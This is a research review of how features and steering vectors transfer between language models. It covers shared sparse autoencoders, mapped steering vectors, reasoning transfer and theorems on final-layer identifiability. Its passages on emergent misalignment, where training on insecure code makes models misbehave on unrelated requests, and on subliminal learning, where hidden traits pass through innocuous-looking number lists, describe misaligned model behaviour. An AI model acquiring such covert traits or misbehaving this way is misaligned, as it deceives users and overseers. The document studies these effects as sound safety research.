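Ognev and colleagues combine these ideas in a dictionary for language models. They trained it on four base models, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, using states from about 85% of the way through each one. Their results therefore provide more evidence about late states than Jiralerspong and Bricken's results or Lan and colleagues' best scores. The dictionary has 32,768 features, 128 of which are active at a time, and each model has its own encoder and decoder.

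The four models' states differ in length by up to three orders of magnitude, so simply adding their scores would let one model decide almost everything. In a trial without any correction, Gemma accounted for 93% of the total. Ognev and colleagues therefore divide each model's list of activations $a_m$ by its length before adding them up, and the selected set of features is

$$I = \mathrm{TopK}_k\left(\sum_m \frac{a_m}{\|a_m\|}\right)$$

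For example, suppose there are two models and three features, and $k = 1$. The first model's activations are (3, 4, 0) and the second's are (0, 600, 800). The plain sum is (3, 604, 800), so TopK would choose the third feature, which isn't active in the first model. Dividing the activations by their lengths, 5 and 1,000, gives (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). These sum to (0.6, 1.4, 0.8), so TopK chooses the second feature, which is active in both models. The division affects only the selection, and the reconstruction uses each model's original activations.

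Training uses this joint selection only about half the time. Otherwise one model, chosen at random, selects the features for all four. This prepares each encoder to work alone, as it must when someone studies a single model.

With each encoder used alone, the shared dictionary explained an average of 80.3% of the variance in the models' states. SAEs trained separately for each model explained 83.1%, so the shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as they did. Ognev and colleagues also put the reconstructed states back into the models and measured the next-token loss. On a scale from 0 (every state replaced with the average state) to 1 (the model left unchanged), the shared dictionary scored 0.957 and the separate SAEs 0.963.

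Cross-reconstruction takes the features computed from one model and decodes them into another's state. Averaged over the twelve ordered pairs of models, this explained 74.9% of the variance with joint selection, compared with 79.9% when a model's own features went through its own decoder. Cross-reconstruction rescales the features using information from the receiving model's own state, which helps it somewhat. But even with a less thoroughly trained version of the dictionary, it explained more variance than a direct linear map between the models for every pair, averaging 73% compared with 61%.

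Ognev and colleagues then tried something close to stitching. They computed features from one model alone, decoded them into another and ran the second model's remaining layers on the result. The score averaged 0.94 on the scale from 0 to 1, slightly below the 0.95–0.97 for the receiving model's own features. They used a fixed scale for each pair here, so the score doesn't depend on the extra information. This is good evidence that the last layers of models from different developers can work from one another's translated states on ordinary text. However, the output wasn't identical. The divergence from the untouched model's next-token probabilities roughly doubled, from about 0.3 to between 0.45 and 0.65, even though the loss hardly changed. This can happen because two models can predict the actual next token about equally well while spreading the remaining probability differently.

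Depth made some difference. In an earlier round of experiments that used less data, cross-reconstruction explained 65% of the variance at the middle of the models and 60% at the later cut.

### Whether joint training creates the sharing

Joint selection forces all four models to have the same active features on every token. High correlations between their activations are then partly a result of the method. Ognev and colleagues tested this by having each encoder select its own 128 features without access to the other models. They did the same with SPARC and a universal SAE, which they trained on the same text. The table shows the median correlation of a feature's activations between models:

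| Dictionary | Joint selection | Each model alone |
|---|---|---|
| SharedSAE | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| SPARC | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Universal SAE | (not applicable) | 0.00 |
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | (not applicable) | 0.43 |

The objection clearly matters for SPARC, which had the highest score with joint selection but a median of zero without it. That median overstates the problem, though. When Gemma selected features alone, it used only about 7,700 different ones, and on those its correlations with the other models were between 0.74 and 0.77. The other three models used many more features, most of them rarely and with no agreement, and these rare features brought the median down to zero.

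SharedSAE's correlation fell only from 0.90 to 0.79. On a typical token, all four encoders independently selected 59 of the same 128 features, compared with about three expected by chance. An encoder working alone receives only its own model's state, so it can agree with the others on new text only if that state contains the relevant information. The agreement also persisted on Wikipedia, which wasn't in the dictionary's training data, with a median correlation of 0.72.

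This answers the objection to joint selection but not to joint training, because the cross-reconstruction loss trained each encoder to agree with the others. In a trial without that loss, the dictionary described each model almost as well as before, with 94.3% of the dedicated SAEs' performance instead of 94.5%. But the median correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70, and the variance explained by cross-reconstruction fell from 60% to 4%. The same four models therefore allow two dictionaries that describe each model about equally well, and joint training selects the one whose features align much better across models. It can't add information that a model lacks, but it does determine how the dictionary divides the model's existing information into features.

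Ognev and colleagues also reply that new models can be added to the dictionary after training. They froze a dictionary trained on three of the models and fitted only an encoder and decoder for the fourth. On its own, the fourth model reached about 98% of the performance of its dedicated SAE, with the same median correlation as in the original dictionary. Hunyuan-1.8B, from a developer with no model in the original set, slightly exceeded its dedicated SAE. These results show that the features aren't peculiar to the models used to train the dictionary. But the new encoders were also trained partly on the features selected using the original models, so the test doesn't remove the training pressure toward agreement.

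Each encoder is, in effect, a large set of simple probes. The correlations show that the same thousands of properties can be read from all four models. This is much more than a single probe could show, but it still tests only what can be read from the models. Evidence that doesn't rely on the selection of features is weaker. The arrangement of the features' output directions had an SVCCA similarity of 0.34 between models, compared with 0.17 when Ognev and colleagues shuffled the pairs.

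### The same feature, used differently

Suppose two language models answer a company's customers, and both have a feature for anger that is active on the same messages. The correlation between the two features' activations would be close to 1. Yet the models respond differently, because the later layers use the feature to favour an apology in one model and to favour passing the conversation to a person in the other.

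Ognev and colleagues looked for this kind of difference and describe the functional alignment of their features as partial. They wrote a description for each of 100 features and scored it separately in every model. Between models, the scores for how clearly the description identified the feature correlated at 0.93, but the scores for whether changing the feature had the described effect correlated at only 0.37, or 0.46 with another way of choosing the descriptions.

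They also added 280 features to each model's state, one at a time, and listed the 30 tokens whose logits rose most. The median overlap between two models' lists was 0.19, compared with zero for mismatched features. The true agreement must be somewhat higher, because the comparison counted only identical strings. For example, a feature for layers of rock promoted English words such as "sedimentary" in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen.

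*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports a much wider gap between architectures than Wang and colleagues' correlations indicated. The paper compares circuits in Mamba and a Transformer and finds a similarity of 0.78 for activations but only 0.23 for function, with just 5% of features transferable. This suggests that similar-looking features often encode different information.

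Some features have little effect on the output in any model. When Ognev and colleagues steered with shared features, broad topics such as geology shifted what all four models wrote, but features that detect particular tokens, such as the names of months, had no such effect at any steering strength. Token-detecting features also match best between models, so a high average correlation can come in large part from features that hardly influence the output.

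## Steering vectors carried from one model to another

Ognev and colleagues found that a shared feature can be active on the same texts in two models but promote different words in each. Steering experiments test behaviour directly. Researchers take a vector that shifts one model's behaviour, use a fitted map to translate it into a second model's coordinates, add it there and observe the output. Several groups report success between models of different sizes and from different developers. The significance of these results depends on how the researchers fitted the map and whether an unrelated vector of the same length would have worked as well.

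### Making a vector and translating it

A steering vector usually comes from prompts that differ in one respect. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, gave a model the same requests under two system prompts (instructions that precede the conversation). One was neutral and the other expressed a trait, such as "You love cats." If $h(s, x)$ is the model's state at a chosen layer for system prompt $s$ and request $x$, the vector is the average difference over $n$ requests:

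$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[h(s_{\text{trait}}, x_i) - h(s_{\text{neutral}}, x_i)\big]$$

Each request appears on both sides of the subtraction, so most of its content cancels. Steering replaces the state $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ while the model generates text. A strength $\alpha$ that is too low has no effect, and one that is too high makes the text incoherent.

For example, suppose model A's state has three numbers and the trait is cheerfulness:

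| Request | State, cheerful prompt | State, neutral prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | (4, 1, 2) | (1, 1, 0) | (3, 0, 2) |
| Two | (5, 3, 3) | (4, 1, 1) | (1, 2, 2) |

The average difference is $v = (2, 1, 2)$, which has length 3. Model B's state has only two numbers. Suppose that the best affine map from A's states to B's is

$$b = Ta + c, \qquad T = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad c = (20, 5)$$

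The translated vector is $Tv = (2 - 1 + 2,\ 2 + 2) = (3, 4)$, without the constant $c$. Translating the four states first gives the same result. The states from request one become (25, 9) and (20, 7) in B, which differ by (5, 2), and those from request two become (25, 14) and (24, 8), which differ by (1, 6). The average of these differences is again (3, 4), because $c$ is part of every translated state and cancels in the subtraction. Adding $c$ to the vector would give (23, 9), and adding it to the opposite vector would give (17, 1). Both would push B in nearly the same direction, although one should make it more cheerful and the other less.

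A map to a smaller space also sends some nonzero vectors to zero. Here $T$ sends (3, 1, −2) to (0, 0), so if A represented formality along that direction, a formality vector would become zero when translated. A map from two dimensions to three puts every translated vector in one plane, so it can't produce a vector that points outside that plane.

The translated vector has length 5 instead of 3, but neither number says how hard to push B. Models' states differ greatly in length, and a least-squares map tends to shrink whatever it predicts badly. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Master Key Hypothesis*, therefore use only the vector's direction and restore the state's original length afterwards:

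$$\tilde h = \frac{h}{\|h\|} + \alpha\,\frac{Tv}{\|Tv\|}, \qquad h' = \|h\|\,\frac{\tilde h}{\|\tilde h\|}$$

If B's state is (24, 7), with length 25, and $\alpha = 0.5$, then $\tilde h = (0.96, 0.28) + (0.3, 0.4) = (1.26, 0.68)$. Rescaling this to length 25 gives about (22.0, 11.9). The state that reaches the later layers has turned towards the vector but kept its original length. In Zhang and Xin's failed transfer, by contrast, the raw translated states were about 80 times too short. Other researchers skip the rescaling and tune $\alpha$ by hand.

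From this point on, all the computation is B's own. For a small push, the change in B's logits is approximately

$$\Delta z \approx \alpha\, J_B(h)\, T v$$

where the matrix $J_B(h)$ describes how much each logit changes when each number in the state changes. It depends on B's later layers, B's readout and the current input. Model A supplies only $v$, so successful steering is weak evidence that the two models' later layers work alike.

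### Maps fitted on paired activations

The most direct way to get $T$ is to run the same texts through both models and fit the map to the pairs of states. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, did this for the chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using least squares with no constant term. For seven of their eleven concepts, the model had to choose between two answers, and they measured the probability of the answer that fits the concept. The seven include corrigibility (accepting changes to one's goals) and myopic reward (preferring a small reward now to a larger one later). For happiness and fear, another language model rated the emotion in the output from 0 to 10.

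Huang and colleagues fitted each map twice, once on the texts for the concept being transferred and once on texts for a different concept. The paired figures in the table are for vectors from the two other models.

| Receiving model and concept | No steering | Own vector | Transferred, map from same concept | Transferred, map from another concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, corrigibility | 63.8% | 91.2% | 91.4%, 91.4% | 73.6%, 84.0% |
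| Qwen2, corrigibility | 54.3% | 74.1% | 75.1%, 75.2% | 74.2%, 67.2% |
| Llama 3.1, myopic reward | 61.9% | 90.5% | 89.0%, 90.1% | 87.0%, 87.8% |
| Llama 2, happiness | 5.6 | 8.5 | 9.2, 8.9 | 6.3, 5.7 |
| Llama 2, fear | 5.7 | 7.3 | 8.8, 8.0 | 5.6, 5.6 |

When the map is fitted on texts for the same concept as the vector, transferred vectors work about as well as the receiving model's own. The method nearly guarantees this. With fewer texts than dimensions in the states, the map can usually fit every pair of states exactly. It then sends each difference between two texts in model A to the corresponding difference in model B. The average difference in A therefore becomes the average difference in B, which is B's own steering vector, regardless of what the two models have in common. Consistent with this, 10 of the 108 transfers with such maps did worse than no steering, and in all ten the receiving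 model's own vector also did worse than no steering.

The last column is a better test because the map was fitted without the concept being transferred. In that column, 22 of the 108 transfers did worse than no steering, according to the paper's tables. (The text of the paper gives 4 failures for the first kind of map and 17 for the second, each out of 216, but its tables list only 108 transfers of each kind.) For the same seven concepts, 4 of 42 transfers failed when measured by the probabilities of the two answers, and 16 of 42 failed when measured by ratings of what the models wrote. Huang and colleagues seem to have paired concepts within the same collection, so a map for one set of two-option questions was probably fitted on another set in the same format, which would make the transfer easier.

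They also tried random matrices in place of the fitted map, and the probability of the matching answer was near 50% for almost every concept. They take this as evidence that the fitted map matters. However, a random matrix can make a vector many times longer, and a long enough steering vector would probably override the effect of the question and leave the model choosing between the two answers at random. A random vector of the same length as the translated one would be a fairer control.

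Fitting the maps on unrelated, general text avoids the circularity. Chen and colleagues translated language vectors with such maps, and many of the vectors still worked.

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, offer a reason to expect affine maps to work. They propose that models trained on the same data express their states as combinations of one universal set of basis features. If $f(x)$ lists the strengths of these features for a text, A's state is $Pf(x)$ and B's is $Qf(x)$. If $f(x)$ can be recovered from A's state, some matrix turns A's state into B's. A small model may not meet this condition, because it has less room for features and may not represent every one the large model uses. Bello and colleagues tested the hypothesis by steering large models with vectors from small ones, and concluded that small models can guide the behaviour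 of large ones. Balasubramanian and colleagues list this study and *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) as parallel work on maps between models of different sizes.

### Maps fitted on readout vectors

A map between two models with the same tokenizer can be fitted without running any text, because each token has a readout vector in both models and these vectors can be paired. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) used 100,000 tokens to fit a matrix $A$ that turns the first model's readout vectors into the second's. They then used $A$ to translate steering vectors from the middle layers.

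Surprisingly, a map $A$ fitted at the very end of the network also works in the middle, which Lee and colleagues explain by the residual stream. A vector $v$ added early is still present in the final state unless a later layer cancels it, so it directly adds $u_t \cdot v$ to the logit of token $t$, where $u_t$ is the token's readout vector. After translation, the direct contribution in the second model is about $(Au_t)\cdot(Av)$. The two models then favour the same tokens if $A$ preserves angles, meaning it is close to a rotation with uniform scaling. A map that stretched some directions more than others could fit the readout vectors perfectly and still change which tokens the steering vector promotes.

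Lee and colleagues compared the angles between token vectors across models. They computed the cosine similarity of every pair among 20,000 tokens in each model, then correlated these similarities between models. The correlations were high for the readouts of most models in the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families but low for Gemma 2, even between models within that family.

The tests covered transfers within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families. For most of the seven behaviours, translated vectors from Llama 3 1B and 3B shifted the 8B model's answers to two-option questions much as its own vectors did. Translation also preserved the tokens that a vector promotes. A myopic-reward vector moved from the 8B model to the 3B model promoted tokens such as "simpler" and "immediate", and the reverse of a vector from a later layer promoted "wait". In GPT-2, subtracting a translated toxicity vector usually reduced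 toxic output about as much as subtracting the model's own.

This is better evidence of a shared route to the output than Huang and colleagues' main result, because the map was fitted without the steering prompts. The evidence applies mainly to the direct route from the vector to the readout. The layers in between also respond to the vector, as Wu and colleagues' results with tool vectors showed, and Lee and colleagues' explanation doesn't cover what those layers add.

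### Shared reference prompts

The method in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (Kim and Han, 2026) needs neither a shared tokenizer nor a fitted map. Like the relative representations used to join image networks, it describes vectors by their angles to a set of anchors. The anchors are 300 short prompts, 20 from each of 15 standard benchmarks. For each model, Kim and Han record the state at the last token of every anchor, subtract the average and scale the results to length 1 to form the rows of a matrix $\hat A$. For a steering vector $v$ of length 1, $\hat A v$ is a list of 300 cosines that can be compared directly with lists from other models.

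To steer a new model, Kim and Han average the lists from several source models into one canonical list $k$ and convert it into the new model's coordinates with

$$v_{\text{new}} = \hat A_{\text{new}}^{\top} k$$

This adds up the new model's anchor directions, each weighted by its cosine in the list. The new model only has to process the 300 anchors, not any examples of the behaviour.

The conversion is not an exact inverse. For example, with two anchors in the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) and no centring, the vector (0, 1) has cosines 0 and 0.6 with them. Converting back gives $0.6 \times (0.8, 0.6) = (0.48, 0.36)$, which points mostly along the first axis, although the original vector had no component there. When many anchors are similar, the result leans towards the direction they share.

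Kim and Han compared five models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Phi-4 and Gemma-2-9B) on ten "behavioural axes" such as sentiment, mathematics and toxicity. The cosine similarity between two models' lists for the same axis averaged 0.79 among the first four models but only 0.19 between Gemma and the others. Gemma's similarities to the other models were above 0.6 for mathematics but slightly negative for factual knowledge and science.

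Detection followed the same pattern. A classifier trained on the other models' lists identified which of the ten axes a prompt belonged to 83% of the time on average when the new model was Llama, Qwen, Mistral or Phi, and 16% of the time when it was Gemma, compared with 10% for guessing. With Mistral as the new model, two source models gave almost the same detection accuracy on average as four, and 75 anchors almost the same as 300.

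In their main steering example, Kim and Han steered Mistral with the canonical vector derived from the other four models. They compared it with Mistral's own (native) vector and a random vector of the same length, and reported results for steering strengths from −5 to +5.

| Measure | Vector | −5 | 0 | +5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment (0 to 1) | Canonical | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| | Native | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
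| | Random | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Anger minus joy (−1 to 1) | Canonical | −0.73 | −0.51 | −0.20 |
| | Native | −0.87 | −0.51 | 0.30 |
| | Random | −0.51 | −0.51 | −0.63 |
| Maths problems solved | Canonical | 4% | 64% | 3% |
| | Native | 4% | 64% | 7% |
| | Random | 15% | 64% | 14% |

For sentiment and emotion, the canonical vector produced a little under half of the native vector's shift, and far more than the random vector did. For refusal, the safety-related axis, it produced between 70% and almost all of the native shift, depending on the test. For gender and racial bias, neither the canonical nor the native vector had an effect in a consistent direction. Mistral was an unseen model, and the canonical vector used no labelled examples for it, so the results for sentiment, emotion and refusal are good evidence that models from different developers share part of a steering direction.

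Adding the mathematics vector made the answers look more structured, and subtracting it made Mistral drift into narrative, but accuracy fell sharply in both cases. Random vectors reduced accuracy almost as much, so strong steering in any direction disrupts the calculation. Kim and Han conclude that steering mainly controls behaviour, not the underlying capability.

### Topic, format and the choice of layer

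A vector may not encode what its axis is named for. Four of the ten contrasts compare one benchmark with another. The mathematics vector is the average state for school word problems minus the average for exam questions on other subjects. The toxicity vector compares toxic reader comments with news reports, so it could just as well encode the difference between a comment and a news item. The factual vector compares exam questions with opinion surveys. In each case, the vectors could match across models because of the topic or format of the prompts, even if the models share no behaviour.

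The ten-way classifier probably benefits from this. Its test prompts for each axis come from one benchmark, and it confuses the only two axes that share a benchmark, gender bias and racial bias. With Mistral as the new model, it labelled nearly all the prompts from both axes as gender bias, so it classified 100% of the gender prompts correctly but only 1% of the racial ones. Kim and Han suggest that the two biases occupy a common region, but an equally good explanation is that the classifier recognises the benchmark. Some of the anchors also come from the same benchmarks as the test prompts, though no prompt appears in both sets, so a school maths problem will tend to be close to the 20 school maths anchors in any model.

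This objection doesn't account for the similarity between the models, which is about as high when both sides of a contrast come from one benchmark and so share a format. Across the six contrasts of this kind, similarity among the four models averages 0.78, compared with 0.81 across the four contrasts that mix benchmarks. For refusal and emotion, two of the six, it averages 0.91 and 0.85. The high detection scores, however, are weak evidence about behaviour.

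Kim and Han also chose each model's layer, out of seven candidates, to maximise the similarity between families that they report, so the figure of 0.79 is somewhat inflated. But detection doesn't depend on this choice. When they used the layer five-eighths of the way through each of the five models, ten-way accuracy averaged 74%, compared with 70% for the selected layers.

That comparison also suggests that Gemma is less isolated than it seems. The standard deviation across the five models fell from 0.27 to 0.18. With an average of 74%, it could not have been that low if Gemma had stayed near 16%, so Gemma's accuracy must have risen, probably to around 40%. Gemma's own layer was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from using different layers in the other models.

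Angle-based comparisons may also exaggerate Gemma's differences. Kim and Han, like Lee and colleagues, compare cosines, which are sensitive to stretching that an affine map could undo. Chen and colleagues' affine maps did work for many vectors within Gemma 2, but nobody has tested this explanation directly.

### Effects that stop at the family boundary

A vector for a trait can also have effects unrelated to the trait's meaning. Blank and colleagues studied these effects in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues had discovered. A "teacher" model is told in its system prompt that it loves owls, and it generates lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on these lists then comes to prefer owls too, although the lists contain no reference to owls. This works mainly when the teacher and student start from the same model.

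Blank and colleagues found that a single steering vector accounts for most of the effect. They computed $v$ from the teacher's system prompt, as in the formula above, and found that training moved the student's states in nearly the same direction. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the students acquired almost none of the preference. When they steered the teacher with the vector instead of the system prompt, the students acquired it. The vector must therefore change which numbers the teacher writes, in a way that a copy of the same model can learn.

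To see why this fails between models, the researchers made vectors for four animals and six emotions in both Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B. They then steered each model with its own vector for a trait and measured how well it predicted text that it or the other model had written under the influence of that trait. Each vector stayed in the model it came from, so none had to be translated. Steering reliably improved a model's predictions of its own text, whether that text was about the trait or consisted only of numbers. But OLMo's vectors made no difference to its predictions of Qwen's text about the trait, and made its predictions of Qwen's numbers worse. With two versions of OLMo-3, however, steering each one improved its predictions of the other's text in every setting.

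Blank and colleagues infer that a steering vector has some effects common to all models and others specific to one. A vector for loving cats might make both Qwen and OLMo name the cat as their favourite animal, but it changes the numbers they choose in unrelated ways. This matters for predicting whether two models will choose alike, because the same vector can lead them to different options when the options' meanings don't settle the choice, as with arbitrary numbers. The evidence is limited to one pair of model families, and a model's predictions about another model also depend on how similar their styles are.

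Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether a translated vector does anything that a random one wouldn't. In emergent misalignment, training a model on insecure computer code makes it misbehave on unrelated requests. Syed trained four small models on such code (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Ministral-3-3B) and gave each 115 prompts. Syed measured the change by counting the answers to non-coding prompts that contained code or references to insecure code. Each model's vector was its average last-layer state after training minus its average last-layer state before. Subtracting this vector should undo the change.

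Subtracting a model's own vector improved all four models. In Llama, it reduced the number of such answers from 83 to 32. Random vectors of the same length had less than half the effect in every model except Gemma, where the result depended on which random vector Syed used.

Syed then translated the vectors with maps fitted on paired activations. Six of the twelve transfers between models had a clear effect, and some looked as good as the original:

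| Receiving model | Before | After subtracting own vector | Before | After subtracting translated vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 83 | 32 | 79 | 33 (from Qwen) |
| Qwen | 70 | 32 | 70 | 27 (from Gemma) |
| Ministral | 55 | 17 | 55 | 30 (from Qwen) |

But in all six cases, a random vector of the same length had at least half as much effect as the translated one. A vector at right angles to the translated one also did in five of the six. Syed concludes that the translated vectors influence behaviour but are not specific to the misalignment, and warns that using them as a correction would disrupt the model unpredictably.

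Length may explain part of this result. In Qwen, random vectors had little effect at the length of Qwen's own vector but a large effect at the length of the vector translated from Gemma. The map therefore probably produced a longer vector, strong enough to suppress the code in almost any direction. Rescaling the translated vectors might have shown whether they had a specific effect. The models are also small, and a vector at the last layer has only the readout after it, so it can hardly affect earlier stages of the computation. In an additional control, training Qwen on secure code seemed to leave no detectable shift in its states, with an effect size of exactly 0.0. This is hard to believe, because any such training should shift them a little.

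The results of Syed and of Kim and Han conflict less than they seem to. Kim and Han used models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, layers in or near the middle, and broad contrasts, such as anger and joy, found in the ordinary text every model is trained on. Their translated vectors did beat a random vector of equal length. Syed's vectors represent a change that recent training had produced separately in each model. It makes sense that vectors for broad contrasts transfer more easily between model families, and Wu and colleagues' failure to transfer tool vectors between families also suggests that narrower vectors are harder to transfer. Huang and colleagues' comparisons can't settle the question, because their random control wasn't a vector of matching length.

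### Transferring a way of reasoning

Balasubramanian and colleagues hypothesize that a capability, such as step-by-step reasoning, corresponds to a direction in a small subspace of a model's states, and that a linear map can carry this direction to another model and elicit the capability there. They call this the Master Key Hypothesis.

Their method compares a source model with and without the capability. The difference between its states in the two conditions gives a vector at each layer. To translate these vectors for the target model, they collect states from both models on a small set of questions. They find the $k$ directions along which each model's states vary most and fit a $k \times k$ matrix between the two sets of directions, because they have too few questions to fit a map across all the dimensions. They match layers by relative depth, so layer 10 of 20 goes with layer 20 of 40.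 They then add the translated vectors at every layer while the target model generates text, with the length reset described above.

The two conditions in the first experiment were a prompt for only the final answer and a prompt to think step by step. The table gives base models' accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems.

| Receiving model | Vector from | Answer-only prompt | Answer-only prompt plus vector | Step-by-step prompt |
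|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | 14B | 9.2% | 56.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 7B | 16.0% | 74.4% | 77.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1B | 10.0% | 63.4% | 53.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 13B | 10.0% | 36.1% | 53.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2B | 3.0% | 60.1% | 66.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9B | 5.8% | 9.5% | 13.3% |

The vector has roughly the same effect as the step-by-step prompt. The steered models also wrote longer answers, which is consistent with showing their working.

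The Gemma rows show that the ability comes from the model receiving the vector. Gemma-2-2B solves only 13.3% of the problems even when asked to reason step by step, but its vector raises the 9B model from 3.0% to 60.1%. The 2B model lacks the ability, so its vector must have triggered a way of working that the 9B model's own layers could already carry out. The 9B model's vector hardly helps the 2B model, which has little to trigger. Huang and colleagues found a similar effect with a safety-related behaviour. Their vector from Qwen2-0.5B had a stronger effect on Qwen2-7B than on the model it came from. Balasubramanian and colleagues also conclude that their method can only elicit capabilities already dormant in the model.

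A second experiment used the difference between a base model and its post-trained version, which has had further training on reasoning and instructions. This time all the models received step-by-step prompts, so the vector had to add something beyond what the prompts did. A vector from Qwen3-4B raised Qwen3-14B-Base's score on one maths test from 61.1% to 71.3%, above the post-trained 14B model's 67.8%. The gain over the base model is more informative than the comparison with the post-trained 14B model, which did worse than the post-trained 4B model on all four tests. That gain averaged 6.4 percentage points across the four tests, using a vector and a map from a different maths dataset. The same procedure in reverse, from 14B to 4B, lowered the score on the first test from 52.3% to 49.5%, though a vector made from examples of the test itself raised it to 58.9%.

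Steering also made the models start their answers with a much smaller range of words. A good opening can improve the rest of the answer, because a language model builds on its own text. Balasubramanian and colleagues see this as support for the view that post-training mostly makes a model choose good lines of reasoning it could already produce. They mainly compare steered models with unsteered ones. A comparison with random vectors whose strength was tuned equally well would show how much of the gain depends on the vector's direction. Most of the transfers were between models of the same family, although preliminary experiments with step-by-step reasoning also produced gains across families.

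Kim and Han's mathematics vector only lowered accuracy, but it came from a different contrast than the vector that produced these gains. Kim and Han compared maths problems with other questions, so their vector mostly encodes a prompt's subject, which Mistral could already identify. Balasubramanian and colleagues compared two ways of handling the same problem, which cancels out the subject and leaves the difference in method.

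## What mathematics says about final layers and choices

A model that receives a whole translated state or just a steering vector still uses its own later layers to produce an output. How closely those layers resemble another model's is mostly found by experiment, but the last step, the readout, is simple enough for exact proofs. The central theorem is that two models with exactly the same output probabilities have the same final states, up to a linear map. This doesn't imply that models with similar outputs have similar states, or that models with the same states make the same choices.

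### Why equal probabilities fix the final state

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider all models with a softmax readout, written here as

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the final state for input $x$, and $g(y)$ is the readout vector for output $y$. In a language model, $f(x)$ is the state after the last rescaling step. If the readout also adds a constant to each logit, one can append a 1 to the state and the constant to the readout vector.

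Suppose a second model, with final states $f'(x)$ and readout vectors $g'(y)$, gives the same probabilities for every input. The proof has four steps:

1. Divide the probability of output $a$ by that of output $b$. The sum in the denominator cancels, which leaves $e^{f(x)\cdot(g(a)-g(b))}$. The second model must have the same ratio.
2. Take logarithms. This gives $(g(a)-g(b))\cdot f(x)=(g'(a)-g'(b))\cdot f'(x)$.
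3. If the states have $M$ numbers, repeat this for $M$ pairs of outputs. With the differences between readout vectors as the columns of two matrices, $L$ and $L'$, the equations become $L^{\top}f(x)=L'^{\top}f'(x)$.
4. If both matrices are invertible, $f(x)=Af'(x)$, where $A=(L^{\top})^{-1}L'^{\top}$.

The matrix $A$ depends only on the readout vectors, so it is the same for every input. The differences between readout vectors also correspond, but through the inverse transpose of $A$:

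$$g(a)-g(b)=(A^{-1})^{\top}\big(g'(a)-g'(b)\big)$$

For example, suppose a model has two numbers in its state and three outputs, with readout vectors (1, 0) for "yes", (0, 1) for "no" and (0, 0) for "wait". In the state (3, 1), "yes" is $e^3$, or about 20, times as probable as "wait", and "no" is $e^1$, or about 2.7, times as probable as "wait". The logarithms of these ratios are 3 and 1, so the probabilities determine the whole state. Any other two-number model with the same probabilities must produce the same logarithms through its own readout, so its state and readout vectors determine the first model's state.

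### What each condition contributes

The proof applies only when a model has more outputs than its state has numbers. Without "wait", the probabilities in the example would depend only on the difference between the two numbers. Another model could then add the length of the input to both numbers and give the same probabilities, but no linear map would relate its states to the original ones. GPT-2 has enough outputs, with about 50,000 tokens and at most 1,600 numbers in its state, but a ten-class image classifier with a 512-number state does not.

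The readout vectors must also differ in enough independent directions. If a state has three numbers but every readout vector has a zero in the third place, the third number can be anything without changing the probabilities. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) prove in *All or None* that in such cases only the parts of the states that affect the dot product have to be linearly related. The result also covers models with states of different sizes, which can have identical probabilities only if the same number of dimensions matters in both. Directions with little effect on the dot product do occur in practice, as with the entropy features in GPT-2 small.

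The proof also depends on the form of the output. If a model applied a further nonlinear function to the dot products, the second step would no longer give linear equations. If two models agree only on the tested inputs, the theorem relates their states on those inputs but not on others.

The theorem covers only the final state. The function $f$ can be any computation, with any architecture and number of layers, so two models could compute the same final state in quite different ways. A similar theorem for earlier layers is an open problem.

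Real models never match exactly, but their final states can come close to the predicted relation, as Roeder and colleagues found. In one experiment, they trained two small word-prediction models on the same text, with each state consisting of two numbers. A linear map brought the models' states close together, and the match improved with more data, larger networks and longer training.

### Nearly equal probabilities

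*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that two models' probabilities can be almost equal, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, while their final states are far from any linear relation. Such pairs of models exist for any positive limit on the divergence, however small.

A simplified version of their construction uses four labels and two-number states. Each model's readout vectors have length 10 and point in four directions at right angles. Going round the circle, the order is cat, dog, truck, ship in model 1 and cat, truck, dog, ship in model 2. The state for a photo has length 1 and points in the direction of the correct label. These are the logits for a photo of a cat:

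| Label | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 10 | 10 |
| Dog | 0 | −10 |
| Truck | −10 | 0 |
| Ship | 0 | 0 |

Both models give "cat" a probability of 99.99%, and the KL divergence between them is only 0.0005. With readout vectors of length 3, it would be 0.13. But model 1 assigns "dog" about 22,000 times the probability of "truck", and model 2 does the reverse. This disagreement has little effect on the KL divergence, which weights each label by its probability.

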